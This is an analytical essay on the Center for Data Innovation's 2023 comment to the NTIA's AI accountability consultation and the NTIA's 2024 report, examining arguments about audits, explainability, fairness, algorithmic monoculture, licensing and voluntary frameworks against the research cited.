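# The Center for Data Innovation and ITIF in the NTIA's AI accountability consultation, 2023–2024

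## The 2023 consultation and the Center's filing

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public how to hold AI systems, and the organisations that build and use them, to account. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, answered that audits can measure only some of what people want from AI, that oversight should focus on those who deploy AI, and that existing law and narrow rules for particular industries would work better than a general AI law. In a March 2024 report, the NTIA agreed with parts of this but also recommended requiring independent evaluations of high-risk AI. The Center objected to the turn towards regulation.

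### The NTIA and its request

The NTIA is part of the Department of Commerce. In a press release on the consultation, the NTIA (2023) described itself as the agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, with programmes that deal largely with broadband access and radio spectrum. It could study AI and make recommendations, but its advisory role suggests that it could not itself order a company to submit to an audit. Its eventual recommendations fit that reading, since it addressed them to the federal government as a whole and conceded that some agencies might need new legal powers before they could act.

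On 13 April 2023, the NTIA published a request for comment on AI accountability in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. A request for comment is a notice in which a US agency invites the public to answer questions in writing before it forms a policy. This one was open until 12 June. AI accountability means arrangements under which those who build or use AI must show that it deserves trust, and face consequences when it does not. The 34 questions covered topics ranging from the purpose of these arrangements to the role of government policy. Many concerned audits, assessments, certifications and other forms of "assurance", the agency's word for giving outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. The NTIA compared these with financial audits, which let people rely on a company's accounts.

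The agency took its definition of "trustworthy" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards body. NIST describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. Much of the Center's argument depends on how different these kinds of properties are.

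In a speech presenting the finished report, the NTIA said it had started the project more than 18 months earlier, before ChatGPT was widely known. That may help explain why so many of the notice's examples come from hiring, insurance and lending, although one question is about large language models.

In its notice, the NTIA discussed at length governments that had begun to require audits or were about to. It cited the European Union's audit rules for very large online platforms, the draft EU AI Act, which would require checks on high-risk systems before deployment, and a New York City law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The agency also invited sceptical replies. It asked in question 6 whether some goals of trustworthy AI are unsuited to requirements or standards, and in question 7 whether accountability mechanisms might hinder trustworthy AI. It acknowledged that standards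 would be hard to harmonise where a goal involves "contested moral and ethical judgements".

An audit, in the broad sense, is an evaluation of an AI system against stated claims or criteria, and it is independent when an outside party does it. The NTIA noted in its Federal Register notice that writers used "audit" and "assessment" without standard definitions, often using "audit" for an external review and "assessment" for a company's own review. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), the agency's eventual report, written principally by Ellen Goodman, used "audit" only for independent evaluations. The choice matters when reading the two sides together, because someone can think audits in the broad sense are useful and still oppose a rule that requires an outside party to do them.

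A developer designs and trains an AI model or system. The Center calls whoever puts it to use an operator, while the NTIA uses the term deployer. One company can be both, such as a bank that builds its own model to score loans. Licensing requires an AI system or its developer to get official approval before development or release. The NTIA treats the term as roughly equivalent to certification before release.

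### Who replied

Four days after the deadline, the NTIA had counted roughly 1,447 comments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the overview of its report, puts the final figure at over 1,440 unique comments and says an employee read every one. Some 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Of these 175, industry and its trade associations supplied about 48% (about 84 comments), nonprofit advocacy groups 37% (about 65), and academic and other research organisations 15% (about 26). The breakdown does not list think tanks separately.

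An outside count by Imbue, an AI company that had itself submitted a comment, comes close to these figures. *Where are the good policy ideas?* classified the commenters as 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 76 nonprofits, 27 academic groups and 1,262 individuals. The nonprofit figures probably differ because each counter sorted borderline cases differently. Imbue found that corporations and industry groups generally pushed for self-regulation and, where they accepted rules, for narrow ones, while nonprofits and academics more often asked for enforceable legal standards. It noted exceptions among nonprofits and research groups whose mission is to limit the reach of government.

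The Center is a nonprofit, but its preference for narrow rules put it closer to the corporate side of that divide. It is less clear whether the Center belongs among Imbue's exceptions, since its parent organisation does not describe itself as an opponent of government.

### ITIF and the Center

The Center's parent is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank based in Washington. Robert Atkinson founded it in 2006. In its statement of principles, ITIF calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and holds that public policy should nearly always err on the side of encouraging it. It also favours what it calls limited but smart state action, including public support for research and skills. It accepts regulation that achieves reasonable public-interest goals while hindering innovation as little as possible.

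The Center for Data Innovation is one of ITIF's policy centres. According to its *About the Center*, Daniel Castro heads the Center, which has staff in Washington, London and Brussels and promotes policies meant to maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation in business and government.

Both organizations say their money comes from corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The version online in July 2026 included Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, along with companies from other industries such as Walmart, Visa and Pfizer. The list doesn't include individual amounts, and because it dates from three years after the Center wrote to the NTIA, it doesn't establish who was funding the two organizations at the time. ITIF says an internal code of ethics protects its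 editorial independence. Several of the donors would presumably bear some of the cost of required audits, which is a reason to check the Center's arguments against the research it cites but not evidence that they are wrong.

Well before the consultation, ITIF (2019) set an "innovation principle" against the precautionary principle in a report on AI policy. The precautionary principle places the burden of proof on those who propose a technology that could cause harm. Castro, a co-author and then an ITIF vice president, warned against letting "speculative concerns" hold back concrete benefits. The disagreement with the NTIA arguably starts with this burden of proof, because the agency's conception of accountability makes AI companies responsible for showing that their systems deserve trust.

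Four months before the filing, Castro (2023) turned this outlook into advice for legislators in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*. He advised them to look first for alternatives to regulation, such as industry codes of practice, arguing that companies can write and revise rules faster than governments can. If legislators do regulate, they should set standards for how a system performs and let firms decide how to meet them. In credit scoring, for example, a regulator could require lenders to validate that their models assess risk accurately for every legally protected group, but should not require them to train the models on diverse data. Other principles tell policymakers to enforce existing rules, to regulate sectors rather than technologies, and to address problems such as biased hiring as a whole, whether or not they involve a computer.

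The Center objected to placing a burden on AI that comparable human decisions do not carry, but its argument was not hostile to testing. The validation in the lending example is itself an evaluation against a criterion, and Castro also praised NIST's independent technical reviews of facial recognition.

### The filing

The Center submitted a ten-page comment to the NTIA, dated 12 June 2023, the day of the deadline. Hodan Omaar, then a senior policy analyst at the Center, signed the comment and announced it in the Center's name in *Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability*. Web searches found no separate comment from ITIF, though the docket's own index of commenters would be stronger evidence. It is therefore safest to describe the comment as filed by the Center, as a part of ITIF.

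The notice told commenters that they need not answer everything, and the Center for Data Innovation (2023) chose six questions.

| Question | What the NTIA asked | What the Center answered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Do the goals of accountability conflict with one another? | Explainability and accuracy do: nobody can maximise the first without losing some of the second. |
| 6 | Do some goals resist requirements or standards? | Yes. Robustness and security translate into metrics, but fairness has no single fixed definition. |
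| 7 | Could accountability mechanisms frustrate trustworthy AI, or unduly affect innovation and US competitiveness? | They could, because some harms arise when many firms use the same algorithm, and no one firm controls that. |
| 15a | Where in the value chain should accountability efforts focus? | On operators, with penalties that depend on intent, negligence and harm. |
| 16a | Should mechanisms look only at the model and its data, or at the wider system too? | At the wider system: Boston gave up a promising school-bus algorithm after a public backlash. |
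| 26 | Is the lack of a federal AI law a barrier? | No. Regulators should apply existing law, look for gaps and, where necessary, make narrow rules for each sector. |

Two of these answers restate older positions. The reply to question 26 repeats almost word for word a passage from Castro's ten principles that compares AI to a knife, which regulators treat differently in a hospital and in a kitchen. The reply to question 15a summarises a report that Joshua New and Castro wrote for the Center in 2018. The other four rely mainly on academic research, which they cite.

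The filing's omissions are also somewhat informative. Question 7 was partly about innovation and the competitiveness of American developers, a specialty of ITIF's, but the Center's answer discusses only harms that individual firms cannot prevent alone. The Center did not answer question 28, on what audits cost and who should pay for them, or question 18, on whether AI systems should carry quality certifications at release. The filing does not estimate what any accountability rule would cost, although Castro had insisted in February that legislators count the indirect costs of regulation as well as the direct ones. It also does not mention licensing.

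### The NTIA report

The NTIA published its report on 27 March 2024, more than nine months after the comment period closed. In the meantime, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI developers, and in October 2023 President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that assigned NIST work on testing and evaluation. The report builds on both, as well as on the comments.

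The report's eight recommendations fall under three headings. Under guidance, Goodman proposed guidelines for audits and auditors, better standard disclosures about AI systems, and advice on how existing liability rules apply to AI. The recommendations under support cover investment in people, tools and infrastructure for evaluation, and research into testing. Those under regulatory requirements cover independent evaluations of systems with a high risk of harming people's rights or safety in their context of use, a stronger federal capacity to deal with risks that cut across sectors, and a condition that government contractors and grantees follow sound AI practices. The NTIA (2024) led its announcement with the call for independent audits.

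The Center responded with *NTIA's AI Stance Shows a Worrying Tilt Toward Favoring Regulation*, in which Omaar called the report "a mixed bag", welcomed its proposals on guidance and support, and objected to those on regulation. ITIF (2024) posted the statement on its own site, under the Center's name, the day the report appeared.

The filing cites two works by Goodman, the NTIA report's principal author, with approval. It takes a list of five purposes for audits from *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, which she wrote with Julia Trehu in 2022, and much of its account of the Boston school buses from her 2019 essay. The Center and Goodman thus shared some premises, but the citations don't show that the filing influenced what she wrote for the NTIA.

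The report's central idea is that accountability works as a chain. The first link is information, which includes documentation, disclosures, and access to the system for outsiders. Information makes evaluation possible, including audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Evaluation then provides a basis for consequences through liability, regulation or the market. Goodman said explicitly that none of the early links is enough on its own. A developer that discloses its training data and its model's known limits is not accountable until a regulator, a court or a customer can act on the disclosure. The Center's doubts about explainability and fairness concern evaluation, since a court or regulator can learn from an audit only what the auditor was able to measure.

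## What audits can and cannot measure

The Center's answers on explainability, fairness and shared algorithms all give reasons to doubt that auditing each company's AI would achieve what people want from audits. The research they cite is more useful for designing audits than for arguing against them.

### Explainability and accuracy

The Center for Data Innovation granted that explanations can sometimes reveal whether a model decides on reasonable grounds or relies on a chance pattern in its training data. But it argued that making a system as explainable as possible reduces its accuracy, which can matter more to users. Audits should therefore inspect the parts of a model most likely to produce harmful errors, rather than demand a reason for every decision.

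The claim about accuracy and the advice on audits both come from *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), which models a regulator overseeing a firm such as a lender. The lender can build a model of credit risk that is too complex for the regulator to understand in full, and the regulator's aims differ somewhat from the lender's. The regulator could require a model simple enough to read in full, such as a formula with a few variables, or it could allow a complex model and judge it by a simplified description, which the paper calls an explanation.

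The usefulness of a model's description depends heavily on what it covers. An "agnostic" explainer summarises how the model behaves on average, as many existing tools do. A "targeted explainer" concentrates on the variables most closely related to the harm that concerns the regulator. For discrimination in lending, those are the variables most related to differences between groups.

Blattner and colleagues tried this on credit bureau data, training a model with more than 500 variables on over 200,000 borrowers. In the July 2023 version of their paper, dated a month after the filing, an unconstrained lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A very simple model narrowed that gap by only 1.0 point and predicted risk considerably worse. A complex model that had to satisfy an agnostic explainer cut the gap to 0.9 points. With a targeted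 explainer, the gap fell close to zero and the model still predicted risk well.

This is good evidence for targeted audits, at least in consumer lending. The claim that explainability reduces accuracy is less certain, because Blattner and colleagues attach conditions to it. In their model, full transparency is the best policy when the lender's aims are very far from the regulator's, or when a simple model loses little accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, and where they are, choosing an explainable model doesn't reduce accuracy. Any loss of accuracy should therefore be measured case by case.

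The Center also did not mention that the gap closed because the regulator could restrict which models the lender used. The study supports asking narrower questions in an audit, but also giving the regulator some power to act on the answers.

On trust, the Center cited an experiment by Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They recruited 327 people online, of whom 286 gave usable answers, and asked them to imagine running a company's social media. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with an AI system's verdict on display, and finally answered 19 questions about trust. Depending on the group, the system was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It gave no explanation, highlighted the words that had really driven its verdict, or highlighted words at random.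 The average trust scores were:

| System's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The Center correctly reported that accuracy mattered most and that either kind of explanation lowered trust in the best system. But it also stated as fact that explanations lower trust by unsettling users' existing picture of how things work, which Papenmeier and colleagues offered only as an interpretation.

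Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often people abandoned a correct label for the system's wrong one, a measure the Center left out. With the most accurate system, participants did so in 36% of possible cases when they saw a faithful explanation, and in 6% when they saw none. So explanations lowered the trust people reported but seem to have made them more willing to follow a mistake. This is weak evidence, because so accurate a system gave each participant only about one chance to be misled, and Papenmeier and colleagues called the results ambiguous. If the finding holds up, it is a more serious concern about explanations than a lower trust score on a questionnaire.

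User trust is an odd test of an accountability measure, because an explanation that lowers trust may still help an auditor or someone refused a loan find out whether the decision was wrong. The experiment also doesn't show how much accuracy a system loses by being explainable, because Papenmeier and colleagues produced their 76% accurate system by deliberately making a simple model worse.

Goodman agreed in the NTIA report that trade-offs exist, writing that people may have to prioritize some risks and values over others and that commenters wanted government guidance on how to do so. The Center had drawn a compatible but more specific lesson, that auditors should ask for less explanation and look harder for particular errors.

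### Fairness without a single formula

The five audit goals that the Center borrowed from Goodman and Trehu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, are:

- fairness, meaning that the system is not biased against demographic groups
- explainability
- due process, meaning that people can challenge a decision
- privacy
- robustness and security

The Center argued that some qualities, such as robustness, are easy to measure. An auditor can count errors, compare a system's planned and actual behaviour, and estimate where systematic errors occur. But the Center considered fairness subjective and saw no sense in auditing against one fixed definition. It wanted accountability to consider how any decision system, human or algorithmic, affects inequality as a whole.

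Its example was two housing authorities whose AI systems make no errors. One system minimises the number of families who face eviction. The other helps the family most likely to face eviction, then the next most likely, until the money runs out.

Suppose two authorities each have $3,000 and the same four applicants. One family has a 90% chance of losing its home and needs the full $3,000 to avoid that. The other three each have a 60% chance and need $1,000, and smaller sums make no difference. Both authorities' systems work as intended, but the first helps the three families and can expect 0.9 evictions, while the second spends everything on the family in most danger and can expect 1.8.

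Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg proved a more general version in *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks* (2020). In their model, unexpected costs such as medical bills hit families at random, and a family is ruined if its reserves fall below zero. For a family that starts with no reserves, the probability of ruin is the average monthly cost of these shocks divided by the family's monthly income after regular expenses.

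A planner who wants to protect the most vulnerable families ranks them by their probability of ruin. One who wants to minimise the number of ruined families divides that probability by income, because an extra dollar changes more for a family with less. If one family has $1,000 a month and average shocks of $500, and another has $4,000 and average shocks of $2,800, their chances of ruin are 50% and 70%. The planner protecting the most vulnerable helps the richer family first, while the planner minimising total ruin starts with the poorer one. Abebe and colleagues showed that the two rankings can be exact opposites, and wrote that the choice of objective "reflects a societal preference".

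The Center is right that no calculation can choose the goal. But Abebe and colleagues were not writing about audits, and once an authority has declared its goal, an auditor can check whether the system works toward it. The example also concerns who should come first in the queue, which is a separate question from bias against demographic groups. For either authority, an auditor could check whether black and white families in the same circumstances receive the same help. The error counts that the Center recommended for robustness also provide one measure of fairness when an auditor breaks them down by race or sex.

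The law often supplies the standard for an audit. The German Marshall Fund paper discusses a 2021 bill in Washington, DC, that would make businesses audit the algorithms they use in decisions about credit, housing, jobs and similar opportunities. The bill relies on the established idea of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group more than others. Goodman and Trehu thought that with a standard this clear, even a company's audit of itself might be enough. They also described how the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms against a framework covering bias, data quality, privacy and security, and found that only three complied.

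*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes a way to turn legal rules into tests for "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. In one such test, the auditor changes an applicant's race and checks whether the system's recommendation changes. According to the paper, an overly simple test can mislead, and outside testing may not show how to fix a system that fails.

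The Center's own advice on explainability also poses a problem for its argument. The targeted audit in the lending study worked because the regulator had defined unfairness as a difference in approval rates between groups. Without some definition, the audit would have had nothing to target. The Center can reasonably object to a single fairness test for every kind of AI, particularly since companies may do no more than the test requires, as Goodman and Trehu warned. It has a much weaker case against testing whether a particular system complies with the law that governs it.

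The NTIA's approach allows for this. Goodman noted that input and output data may be enough to investigate unlawful discrimination, which the law defines, so auditors don't have to invent their own definition.

She was less confident about the state of the methods. She wrote that more research was necessary before evaluators could produce results that others can compare and replicate, and she called the development of standards "critical". *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that external audits are better than internal ones only if there are credible standards, and that industry should not be trusted to write those standards for itself. Immature standards are a good reason to be cautious about what an audit certifies. More work can improve them, but better methods will not end disagreement about what is fair.

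### Algorithmic monoculture

The Center's remaining argument would apply even if auditors could measure everything perfectly. It said many calls for accountability wrongly assume that society will be as well off as possible if each company prevents the harms of its own AI, because harm can also come from many companies' combined choices. Its example was algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same model or data. It wrote that more than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, screen résumés with one vendor's tools, but gave no source for the figure.

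It compared the problem to the Braess paradox, in which a new road slows traffic. Each driver takes the road because it is the quickest route, and the resulting congestion leaves drivers worse off.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that hiring can work the same way. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Under conditions that several standard ranking models meet, there is a level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the algorithm, even though both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

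A small example shows how. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Rankings follow a Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ raised to the number of pairs in the wrong order, so a smaller φ means a more accurate ranking. (Kleinberg and Raghavan write φ the other way up, as a number above 1.) Let φ be 0.50 for each firm's own ranking and 0.46 for the shared tool. The expected value of a firm's hire is then:

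| | Rival makes its own ranking | Rival uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared tool | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the shared tool whether or not its rival uses it, so both adopt it. Their two hires are then worth 2.472 in total, compared with 2.483 if both had kept their own rankings. The tool raises the expected value of the first hire from 1.429 to 1.472, but the value of the second falls from 1.054 to 1.000 because the second firm works from the same list, with the same mistakes. Separate rankings give a candidate overlooked by one firm another chance with the other, so both firms miss the best candidate 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.7% with the shared tool.

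The loss in this example is less than half of one per cent, and a slightly better tool eliminates it. At φ = 0.44, sharing produces a total of 2.494, which is higher than the total from separate rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which the loss is about 4%, and a common ranking model in which sharing does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a newer theoretical paper, establishes a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind. It concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a serious threat to overall welfare, but leaves the question open for other models. None of these results comes from observing real employers, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it is in practice.

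This research and the Center's conclusion also concern different outcomes. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model defines "welfare" as the quality of the people whom firms hire, whereas the Center warned that rushing to impose accountability on individual companies might make outcomes less fair. An applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use a tool that scores her résumé poorly has a complaint about fairness, but that is a separate harm, which Kleinberg and Raghavan mention without modeling.

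The Center also did not explain how accountability rules would make monoculture worse. The rules might do so if, for instance, only a few large vendors could afford to pass an audit. But the firms in the model converge on one tool without any regulation, because it is better for each of them.

In the example, an auditor who examined either firm alone would find that the shared tool ranks candidates more accurately than the method it replaced, and would have no reason to object. Every firm could therefore pass its audit even if the firms together hired worse candidates. Goodman and Trehu had already noted in the German Marshall Fund paper that audits may miss this kind of problem. Dropping the individual audits would not reveal how many employers share a tool, so the natural remedy is for someone to look across firms as well.

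The Center recommended studying the effects in each setting before regulating. That is a sensible start, since sharing an algorithm can help. The Center cited economists who found that outcomes improved as school assignment became more centralised, and it said nobody yet knew whether the same would hold for hospitals allocating scarce resources. But researchers cannot study monoculture without knowing who uses which system. Goodman proposed a stronger federal capacity on AI, whose tasks would include keeping registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. If the deployment registry named vendors, researchers could use it to count how many employers rely on the same one and check the Center's figure of 700.

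## Required audits and licences

An audit can be useful even if it should not be mandatory. Requiring audits is also less restrictive than requiring a licence, which a company must have before it can release a system. The Center gave different answers on audits and licences at different times, and not all of them are in its comment to the NTIA.

### What the filing asked for

In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), Omaar wanted audits to target the parts of a model most likely to cause harmful errors. She warned policymakers against "rushing to regulate" before they had studied what affects outcomes such as fairness in each setting. She did not mention licensing or explicitly reject compulsory audits.

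Omaar wanted penalties for operators to depend on intent, negligence and harm. A regulator would step in after an algorithm had caused harm and ask whether the operator could show that it had taken reasonable care. A good audit would help show this, so the threat of a penalty would give companies a reason to pay for audits even if no rule required them. Omaar wrote that this approach would protect the public without "overly burdensome regulations", but she did not say whether an audit requirement would be overly burdensome. Her argument seems to allow a narrow requirement in a single industry, since she accepted rules of that kind where they were necessary, but not a requirement for AI in general.

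### The Center's other statements on licences and audits

The Center had already opposed licences a month before the filing. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to let an agency issue and revoke licences for AI. According to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), Microsoft soon proposed a new agency to license "highly capable" foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Smaller companies and researchers worried that they could not afford to comply.

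Omaar responded on the day of the hearing, in the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making* (2023). She called the idea of a national regulator that licenses AI companies "seriously flawed". She argued that regulators need to know the industry they oversee, because harm in consumer finance looks very different from harm in health care. She added that the United States had never required internet companies to get a federal licence before selling their services, and that existing regulators had adapted to the internet's new risks. Castro made the same point about industries in a news story that ITIF reposted as *Sudden Push to Require Licenses for Advanced AI Sparks Major Debate* (2023), saying that a "one-size-fits-all regulator makes no sense".

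This is a good argument against one licence for everything called AI, but a weaker one against licensing only the most capable models, as Microsoft proposed. Supporters of that kind of licence mostly feared catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and knowing how banks or hospitals work would not help a regulator much with either. The internet example shows that the country can do without licences for a new technology, but most medical devices in the highest risk class, including those that use AI, need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale.

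The Center also disagreed with Microsoft, which appears on ITIF's 2026 list of donors. Because the list is later than the consultation, the disagreement is only weak evidence that the Center does not simply repeat its funders' views.

Castro had criticised professional licensing in his ten principles that February. State bars and medical boards license only people, so they can keep out an AI service that performs as well as a lawyer or doctor. That criticism is about protecting professions from competition and has little to do with whether AI developers need approval.

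The Center's early statements on audits were less definite. When the NTIA opened its consultation in April 2023, Omaar argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI* (2023) that new regulations would bog companies down, since "even the most extensive internal reviews" could not predict every problem. She wanted the government to enforce existing law, which the filing would also recommend, and to hold companies "strictly accountable" for monitoring their algorithms and reducing harm. If reviews before release are bound to miss problems, that is a reason to keep checking a system once it is in use. But voluntary reviews have the same limitation, so this does not show that they are better than required ones.

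The Center supported some legislation. In her statement on licences, Omaar encouraged Congress to pass a national privacy framework and bills that pursue "algorithmic accountability".

She returned to audits in September 2023, in a written statement for ITIF printed in *Senate Hearing 118-600*. She wrote that policymakers should encourage companies to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing risks, but should not treat it as a "silver bullet". She repeated the filing's point that audits can check error rates, but wanted companies to be free to choose the controls that suit their circumstances. She also wanted AI held to the same standard as human decisions, which are not always transparent either.

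In the same hearing record, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a different think tank, attacked required audits much more directly. He predicted that many audits would be obsolete before they were finished and that opponents of AI would use the process to block progress. He also rejected the comparison with financial accounts, where "the numbers either add up or don't". Omaar had similar doubts about measuring subjective values, but she used them to argue for a wider choice of controls.

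### The NTIA's case for requiring evaluations

Goodman thought companies that release AI "should be responsible for proving" that it works as claimed and deserves trust. One way to do this is certification, in which an independent body states that a system has met set criteria. She thought a rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers choose between products, but that requiring certification of every AI system before release would be "impractical" because AI was likely to end up in so many products.

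Some commenters wanted approval before release only for powerful foundation models. OpenAI supported licences for future generations of the most capable ones. SaferAI, a nonprofit, wanted most of the risk assessment to take place before training even began, on the grounds that training could itself be dangerous. Others objected to licences, to required audits, or to both. Their main objections, and the NTIA's responses, were:

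| Objection | Commenters who raised it | The NTIA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Licences protect large companies from new competitors | Engine, which represents startups; Generally Intelligent, the company now called Imbue | Weigh the benefits of proof before release against keeping the market easy to enter |
| Waiting for approval delays products, and even corrections to products already in use | International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) | For certain high-risk systems, a little delay could give oversight time to catch up |
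| Auditing is too immature to be compulsory | TechNet, a technology trade group; Databricks; the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | Develop standards and train auditors, and delay some requirements if necessary |
| Companies should assess themselves | Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives; Developers Alliance | Self-assessment is valuable but probably not enough |
| Audits cost too much, especially for small firms | US Chamber of Commerce | Share standards, build on internal checks and help firms comply |

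Goodman did not cite the Center for any of these objections, which its filing had not discussed.

Voluntary frameworks depend on self-assessment, so the disagreement over it matters most. Goodman accepted that a company's own staff have better access to its systems and that internal methods were more mature than external ones. A company may also examine itself more honestly if it does not have to publish its findings. But it may be too forgiving of its own work, and she wrote that independent evaluations had "proven to be necessary in other domains". She relied largely on comparisons with those domains and offered no study showing that outside AI auditors caught more problems than internal teams.

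The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against dozens of companies for poor data security or broken privacy promises, and in many cases it obtained orders requiring outside audits. These audits are compulsory but follow a specific failure, so the Center's preference for acting after harm is compatible with requiring audits of particular companies. Goodman wanted some checks to happen before anyone was harmed.

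BSA, a trade association for software companies, proposed a compromise that involved more regulation than the Center sought. It asked the government to require companies to carry out their own impact assessments of high-risk AI, without an outside auditor. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, made the same case at the Senate hearing in September 2023, proposing a legal duty wherever AI helps decide who gets a loan, a job or public benefits.

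The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, wanted far more. Its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), submitted the same day as the Center for Data Innovation's filing, called for mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout an AI system's life. It argued that accountability measures would have no meaningful effect without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies.

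The NTIA took a position between these. In her sixth recommendation, Goodman advised federal agencies to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI "as needed", under existing powers or new ones. She conceded that it might not yet be feasible to audit every high-risk system, because there were too few qualified auditors and agreed standards, but she expected requirements to speed up the development of both. Governments hesitate to require audits when there are too few auditors, which leaves auditors with few customers and little reason to build up a business.

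Alan Davidson, then the head of the NTIA, was similarly cautious about timing, estimating that a strong auditing system would take "years" to build, though he wanted to start soon (Communications Daily, 2024). He also told reporters that the meaning of "high risk" would differ by sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024). This brought the proposal closer to the Center's preference for sector-specific rules than the headlines suggested.

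The NTIA was less clear about licensing. In the summary of her report, Goodman wrote that some high-risk systems should be evaluated or certified before release, as already happens in some sectors. In the full recommendation, she asked only for "additional consideration" of certification before release. Since she treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing, she in effect left open the option of licensing some systems but did not recommend it by name.

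### Auditors, engineers and voluntary frameworks

The Center objected most directly to the NTIA's approach in Omaar's reply of 27 March 2024, which ITIF also published. She argued that the United States should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers, integrators and engineers rather than divert those resources to "auditors and lawyers". She also called voluntary frameworks "more adaptable, dynamic, and effective" in a fast-changing field. She gave no figures for either claim. Castro had made similar arguments in 2023 about the cost of compliance and the speed of self-regulation.

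Audits would divert a larger share of a small development budget than of a large one. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another commenter, the Certification Working Group, considered the cost modest compared with that of developing a system. Both could be right, because a $300,000 audit would add 0.3% to a development budget of $100 million but 30% to a budget of $1 million. Limiting the requirement to high-risk systems would not remove the problem, because a small startup can also sell one, such as a hiring tool or a medical product.

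Exempting small firms would help, but Castro had rejected that in his ten principles. He argued that every firm should follow a rule if it is necessary to protect consumers, and that if the rule is too expensive, the government should make it cheaper for everyone. Goodman passed on commenters' suggestions for cutting costs, which fit this advice fairly well. For example, auditors could ask a system specific questions instead of obtaining all its underlying data. She did not estimate how much these suggestions would save.

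The NTIA report supports Omaar's point about people more than her brief statement suggests. Goodman described a shortage of qualified evaluators and wanted to train more students in data science, machine learning and computer science, skills AI developers also look for. In the short run, some new auditors would probably be people who could have been building AI. Goodman also expected proof of trustworthiness to help good products sell, in which case audits could increase the adoption of AI. Neither she nor Omaar measured the overall effect.

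There is better evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about the commitments they made under President Biden. The average score was 52% overall, but 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where secrecy can be sensible. But outsiders cannot rely on promises they have no way to check, and independent evaluations are meant to provide that check.

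Competition may be part of the problem, because a company that spends money on keeping a promise is at a disadvantage against one that does not. Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted SB 53, a California bill that turned some of these voluntary commitments into law, by saying it would "establish a level playing field". Voluntary frameworks may well be easier to update than laws, as Omaar said, but that does not make companies follow them.

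Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

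The New York results raise doubts about the NTIA's plan, but they do not favour voluntary frameworks, since most employers published nothing even with a legal requirement in place. They suggest that a regulator should decide which systems a requirement covers and then check that the audits happen. Goodman's recommendation would allow regulators to decide coverage, because agencies would set the risk categories. Checking the audits would take money and staff, adding to the costs that worried Omaar.

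### What happened to the recommendations

The NTIA's main recommendation later lost political support. The agency's report had built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

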